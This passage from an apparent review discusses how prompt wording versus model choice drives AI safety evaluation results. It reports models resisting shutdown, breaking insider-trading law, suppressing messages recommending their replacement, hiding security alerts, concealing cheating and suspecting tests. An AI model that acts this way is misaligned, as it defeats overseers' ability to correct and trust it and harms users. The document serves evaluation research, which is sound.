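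The instruction "Your goal matters above all else" changes the task because it tells the model how to weigh its goal against other considerations. A model that then breaks a rule may be following its instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a scenario in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down before it had finished its work. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. They concluded that it had been trying to complete what it took to be its main goal, not to preserve itself.

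The line between form and task is not always clear. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, which is a difference in the task. Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The words could be the same in both places, but a system prompt normally carries the developer's authority, so moving an instruction may change what it means.

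The distinction affects what a developer should do. In the invented example, model B breaks rules 5 points more often when the prompt contains an extra neutral sentence. The developer would have to make the model more stable, because banning dangerous instructions would not prevent these failures. Model A's 8-point increase is a response to what the sentence says, so a company could avoid it by leaving such sentences out. A changed task is a legitimate cause of different behaviour, but breaking a rule still counts as a failure if the developer requires the model to keep that rule whatever its goal.

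### When the paraphrase changes the meaning

Paraphrase controls can hide a real effect, because a paraphrase may itself change the meaning. Replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense" might make a patient's pain sound worse, which could reasonably change a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues accept that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to preserve its meaning. They argue that such changes make the test conservative, since the effect of the edit under study has to exceed a larger baseline. A null result therefore means that they could not distinguish the edit's effect from that of a paraphrase, and the edit may still have had an effect.

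This answer works well when the danger is a false accusation of bias. In a safety test, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, so the evaluator should report the effect beyond the control with its interval. An interval from −1 to +2 points would suggest that any effect is small, while one from −10 to +14 would be too wide to rule out a large one.

A control can also be too weak, which makes the edit under study look more important than it is. When Yang and colleagues used a fixed, irrelevant sentence as the control, colourful language flipped 26 percentage points more of the smaller model's answers about managing at home than the control did. With matched paraphrases as the control, the difference was 17 points. That figure may still be slightly too high, because the colourful versions sometimes changed so much text that no paraphrase could match them. *Lost in Translation* (2026)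 reworded test items by machine-translating them into another language and back. Translation through German left 28% of the text fields unchanged and typically changed the models' scores by 0.002, compared with 8% and 0.010 for Japanese.

Evaluators can check the paraphrases before using them. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a language model rewrote 285 prompts, and the researchers dropped any rewrite that either of two judges rejected. The tested models' answers did not affect which rewrites were dropped. The researchers kept 262, then read 50 rewrites themselves and found no changes in meaning.

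Another check is to reverse the edit. *RATE* (2024) used a language model to change one feature of a text, such as its sentiment, and then to change it back. The scores that a second model gave the texts did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting had affected more than that feature. An evaluator can run the same check on prompts by comparing the failure rates of the original and restored versions. If the rates differ, the rewriting has changed something besides the intended feature.

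## What experiments that varied both model and prompt have found

Experiments that tested several models under several prompts have produced conflicting results about whether the model or the prompt matters more. In one, the choice of model accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in refusals. In another, rewording a single scenario made a model that had never broken the law break it in most runs. The conflict is partly real and partly due to which models and prompts the researchers chose and how they summarised the results.

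### Telling requests apart, or refusing more of everything

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at telling them from safe ones, or because it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. They counted a refused unsafe request as a hit and a refused safe request as a false alarm. With H for the hit rate and FA for the false alarm rate, they calculated

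d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Discriminability, d′, is zero for a model that refuses safe and unsafe requests equally often, and it rises as the model gets better at telling them apart. The criterion, c, falls as the model becomes more inclined to refuse.

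Suppose that under a system prompt that favours answering, a model refuses 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones. The z values are 0.643 and −1.751, so d′ is 2.39 and c is 0.55. Under a prompt that favours refusing, it refuses 81% and 7%, so d′ is 2.35 and c is 0.30. The model is no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones under the second prompt, even though the share of unsafe requests it does not refuse drops from 26% to 19%, which looks like a gain in safety.

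The rates in this example are invented to match the study's averages. Across 13 models, c averaged 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusing first, and it was higher under the answering prompts for every model. Clearer instructions also lowered c, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for explicit ones with a fallback rule, but did not significantly change d′. Average d′ was slightly higher under the answering prompts (2.46) than under prompts about evidence (2.25) or clarification (2.28), and most other differences between the eight prompt families were not significant. Across models, d′ ranged from 0.98 to 4.08.

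### How to read the effect sizes

Gupta and Tanwisuth report partial eta-squared, which divides the variation due to one factor by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. The denominator leaves out variation due to the other factors, so the values for different factors can add up to more than 1. The table also gives each factor's share of the total variation, calculated from the study's test statistics.

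| | d′: partial eta-squared | d′: share of total | c: partial eta-squared | c: share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | .914 | 90.7% | .942 | 90.9% |
| Prompt family | .080 | 0.7% | .286 | 2.2% |
| Clarity | .014 | 0.1% | .188 | 1.3% |
| Unexplained | | 8.5% | | 5.6% |

Prompt family has a partial eta-squared of .286 for the criterion but accounts for only 2.2% of the total variation. For discriminability (d′), the unexplained variation is more than ten times as large as the variation explained by prompt family. The statistical model assumed that the effects of model and prompt add, so the unexplained variation includes any interaction between them as well as noise. Gupta and Tanwisuth do note that the direction of the prompts' effects on d′ varied across models.

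The model's large effect also depends on which models the experiment included. Two of the 13 are distilled DeepSeek models that separate safe from unsafe requests poorly. Five others, from Gemma-4-12B to GPT-6 Astra, have d′ values between 2.82 and 3.14. With only those five and the same unexplained variation per condition, the model's partial eta-squared for d′ would have been roughly .2 instead of .914, while the prompt family's would have stayed near .08. Similarly, a more varied set of system prompts would have increased the prompts' effect.

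The three newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests, while the ten open-weight models were each tested on 850. When the researchers restricted all 13 models to the same 28 requests, the prompt family again affected c (.215) more than d′ (.060), so that finding holds up. The ranking of the three newest models is much less secure because only eight of the 28 requests were unsafe. If a model refused all eight and none of the safe ones, under all three wordings of a condition, its d′ would be 4.45 after the study's correction for rates of 0% and 100%. If it refused only seven of the eight, its d′ would fall to 3.48, a drop slightly larger than the reported gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro (4.08) and GPT-6 Astra (3.14).

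The analysis also counts a response that declines a harmful request and offers a safe alternative as a non-refusal, when the judge labels it correctly. A model that tends to redirect users could therefore have a low d′ even if it recognises harmful requests well. However, the judge often mislabelled these responses. In a check of 105 responses from the three newest models, one human rater labelled 27 as safe help, and the judge agreed on only five of them.

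### One scenario in 37 wordings

Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts gave the models different instructions, whereas Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, tried to keep the instructions the same and change only surface details. Their experiment for the Aithos Foundation used a scenario from earlier research in which a model works as a trading agent, receives an illegal tip and can act on it to save its company from bankruptcy. They made 36 altered versions in nine sets of four (full write-up, *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*). Some changed the name of a person, company or stock, some changed the punctuation or sentence structure, and others rewrote the whole text. They gave each version to each of seven models 300 times.

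Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 went from 0% violations under one wording to between 70% and 88% under another. Claude Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models stayed at or near zero under every wording. The ranges for the first three models are too large to be explained by chance. If a model's true violation rate were 50% under all 37 wordings, random variation with 300 runs per wording would typically produce a range of about 12 percentage points.

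A range of 88 points is the gap between the highest and lowest violation rates, so it doesn't show how much rewording a prompt typically changes the rate. A model that broke the law in 88% of runs under one wording and never under the other 36 would have the same range as a model whose rates were spread evenly from 0% to 88%, but their average rates would be 2.4% and 44%. A range also tends to grow as researchers try more wordings. If the effects of wordings follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 2.1 standard deviations with four wordings and 4.2 with 36, even though the model is equally sensitive to wording in both cases.

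Llama broke the law in 77.3% of runs when its company had the original name, WhiteStone Inc., compared with 53.0% for Granite Capital, 43.0% for Meridian Partners and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. These rates span 45 points, but replacing the original name with one of the other three lowered the rate by 16 points on average.

All four models that broke the law did so more often under the published text than on average across the rewordings. A follow-up, *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, used 200 new versions in four length classes, with 100 runs of each. Llama 3.3's violation rate was above 85% on the published text and 1% on much shorter versions, while Claude Sonnet 4 again never broke the law. The Aithos researchers suspect that newer models learned the misbehaviour from copies of the scenario in their training data, although the scenario's creators had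 included a marker meant to keep it out of such data. The evidence for this is indirect. Versions about as long as the original also produced high rates in some models, and much shorter versions have to leave something out, possibly including some of the pressure to break the law.

Both experiments used one scenario, so they cannot show how much wording matters for other kinds of misconduct.

### Twelve features chosen at random

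*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) covered many more situations. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built 11 environments in which a model could act against its users' wishes. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a spam filter could hide a security alert. The researchers collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

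For each run, the software set 12 factors independently and at random. Six were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehaving would serve a purpose, such as whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with the company's, and whether the model faced replacement. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour or to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag for the model's reasoning. The researchers left out a few factors in environments where they did not fit.

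The statistical model was a logistic regression:

log-odds of misbehaviour = b(M, E) + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Each factor F has its own effect c, and b(M, E) is a separate baseline for each combination of model and environment. The baseline accounts for differences between models, so a factor's effect comes from comparing runs of the same model in the same environment.

The four factors with the largest effects were a stated goal, a goal conflict, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently. In 92% of the cases where a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly affected a particular model in a particular environment, it increased misbehaviour. The researchers used the Shapley value to divide the explained variation between the strategic and non-strategic factors. Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half overall, and between 30% and 70%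 for most models.

Changing the name of the reasoning tag, which is close to a pure change of wording, had very small effects. But each estimate is an average over 11 environments and five or six models, so opposite effects on different models could cancel out. More irrelevant material did have opposite effects, increasing misbehaviour in Anthropic's models and decreasing it in Meta's, and it made almost no difference in Google's.

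The published counts also show confounding in a comparison of models. Pooled over all runs, OpenAI's o1 misbehaved 38% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 20%. But the researchers had collected more runs from some combinations of model and environment than from others, to get the most information from their budget. More than a fifth of o1's runs, but only 2.5% of Opus 4.1's, came from an environment about concealing cheating, where o1 misbehaved 88% of the time. If every environment counts equally, the rates are 19% for o1 and 24% for Opus 4.1. With the weights from the researchers' own analysis, which count closely related environments less, both are about 21%. The 18-point gap in the pooled rates therefore came from the sampling plan.

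Järviniemi and colleagues did not use the pooled rates to rank models, and they regard conclusions about differences between models as much less certain than the effects of the factors. They had to redesign their environments repeatedly because the first versions usually produced no misbehaviour. To avoid favouring their own hypotheses, they tested each change on randomly chosen models and factor values. The final environments are still untypical of ordinary use, and the recent Claude models often wrote that they suspected a test. The formula also only partly describes what the models did. In a few combinations the researchers checked, even a version with extra factors specific to each environment explained on average about half of the variation that the settings could explain.

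### When models fail on the same prompts

If a hard prompt is hard for every model, its effect cancels out of the comparison when all the models receive it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested reliability rather than safety. They gave 18 recent models 544 simple tasks, such as counting mugs in a picture, and ran each task six times. The tasks form 136 families of four closely related prompts.

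At least two models failed in 122 of the families, and in 83 of those a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed runs. This figure is less striking than it sounds, because when only two models fail in a family, each on one prompt, one of those prompts must account for at least half of the failures. Kelly and colleagues give a better comparison for families in which three or more models failed. The most-failed prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, and would have accounted for 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt in the family.

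In one family of four prompts about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt. That prompt produced 78 failures in 108 runs (72%), while the other three produced 11 in 324 (3%). An evaluator who gave one model the hard prompt and another model the three easier ones would typically find a gap of nearly 70 percentage points between models of similar ability.

A variant of an item can rename things, rearrange a picture or have a different correct answer, so some of the shared difficulty comes from the task rather than its wording. The researchers also kept only prompts that at least one model from a small panel had failed, so the collection does not represent everyday requests. Sixteen of the 18 models were released after the prompts were finished, so this selection is less likely to have singled out particular models in the test.

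The choice of measure changed the gaps between models considerably. Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 91.2% of single attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 97.8%, a gap of 6.6 points. On the paper's main measure, which requires four correct runs on each of the four prompts in a family, they scored 63.0% and 92.4%, a gap of 29.4 points. Both gaps come from the same set of responses from each model.

### Small prompt effects on summaries and simulated patients

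In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt affected summary quality scores much less than the model did. They asked 15 models to summarise 850 European Union legal documents under three prompts, ranging from a generic prompt to one that specified four sections. For the median model, the overall quality score varied by 0.034 across the prompts. The best and worst models differed by 0.242, so the prompt effect was about 14% of the model effect.

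That percentage compares a range over three prompts with a range over 15 models, and a range over more items is usually larger. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation across prompts is about 29% of that across models, which is still clearly smaller. The models also ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, which would tend to make the differences between them large.

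Small effects can still change a ranking when scores are close. Some models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking when the prompt changed. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.683, so about five in six pairs of models kept their order. Most of the movement was in the middle of the table, while the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading such rankings as broad tiers.

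*SycoEval-EM* (2026) found a similar pattern for a behaviour closer to safety. In this experiment, 19 models acted as emergency doctors while simulated patients tried to talk them into care that went against clinical guidelines. The models gave in at similar rates whichever tactic the patient used, including 36.1% for appeals to fear and 35.4% for persistence. Differences between models made up about 64% of the variance that remained after adjusting for tactic and medical scenario. The rates for each tactic are averages across models, so particular models could still be more susceptible to particular tactics.

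### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Models | What changed in the prompt | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | 13 | Priority and clarity of the system prompt | Refusals | Model about 91% of variation, prompt family 1–2% |
| Henselmans and Prinzhorn | 7 | Names, format and phrasing of one scenario | Insider trading | Ranges of 70–88 points in three models, almost none in others |
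| Järviniemi and colleagues | 23 | 12 features in 11 environments | Unsanctioned actions | Goals and instructions had large effects, tag names very small ones |
| Kelly and colleagues | 18 | Four variants of each task | Wrong answers | Most-failed prompt had 61% of failures, against 43% by chance |
| Dalerci and colleagues | 15 | Three levels of detail | Summary quality | Prompt range 14% of model range |

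The last column mixes shares of variance, ranges and effects on the odds, so its values can't be used to rank the experiments. Depending on the summary measure, the same results could suggest that the model matters more or that the prompt does. Of the seven models in the Aithos experiment, three almost never broke the law and at least three often did. An analysis of variance would therefore attribute a substantial share of the variance to the model, even though wording made an enormous difference to some of the models.

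Violation rates near zero hide the effects of wording. Suppose a rewording multiplies the odds of a violation by ten for every model. A model that commits violations in 10% of runs would then do so in about 53%. A model that does so once in 10,000 runs would do so about once in 1,000, and would have a 74% chance of showing no violations in 300 runs. It would then seem unaffected by the rewording, although its odds had changed by the same factor. Claude Sonnet 4's violation rate in the insider-trading scenario was very low under all the wordings tested, but this is weak evidence that wording has less influence on Claude in general. A scenario that produced violations in 20% or 30% of Claude's runs would be a better test.

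The effect of a prompt also depends on the behaviour being measured. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's data, the same system prompts had a clear effect on readiness to refuse and a much smaller one on discriminability. A test with only harmful requests would have combined the two effects and made the prompts look more useful than they were. A small change in the prompt can turn a refusal into a violation if the model was near the threshold between them. Summaries have no comparable threshold, so a slightly different instruction usually produces a slightly different summary.

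In some experiments, prompts that changed the task had larger effects than prompts that changed only its form. In the tool-call experiment by Cartagena and Teixeira, different system prompts moved each model's safe rate by 21 to 57 points, but under the neutral system prompt, switching between an explicit and a goal-only version of the scenarios had a significant effect on only one of the six models. Goals and instructions also had larger effects than tag names in the experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues. The Aithos results do not fit this pattern, because the company's name affected the results even though it has no bearing on whether insider trading is acceptable. The most likely explanation is that a few models and scenarios are very sensitive to form, which is hard to see in the averages of the larger experiments, and that Aithos happened to study one of those scenarios.

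Gupta and Tanwisuth already have data that could help test this explanation. They wrote three wordings of every combination of priority and clarity but combined them before the analysis, so their published figures do not show how much results varied between wordings of the same instruction. Analyzing the wordings separately would give an estimate of the effect of wording, and of its interaction with the model, for ten models and 850 requests.
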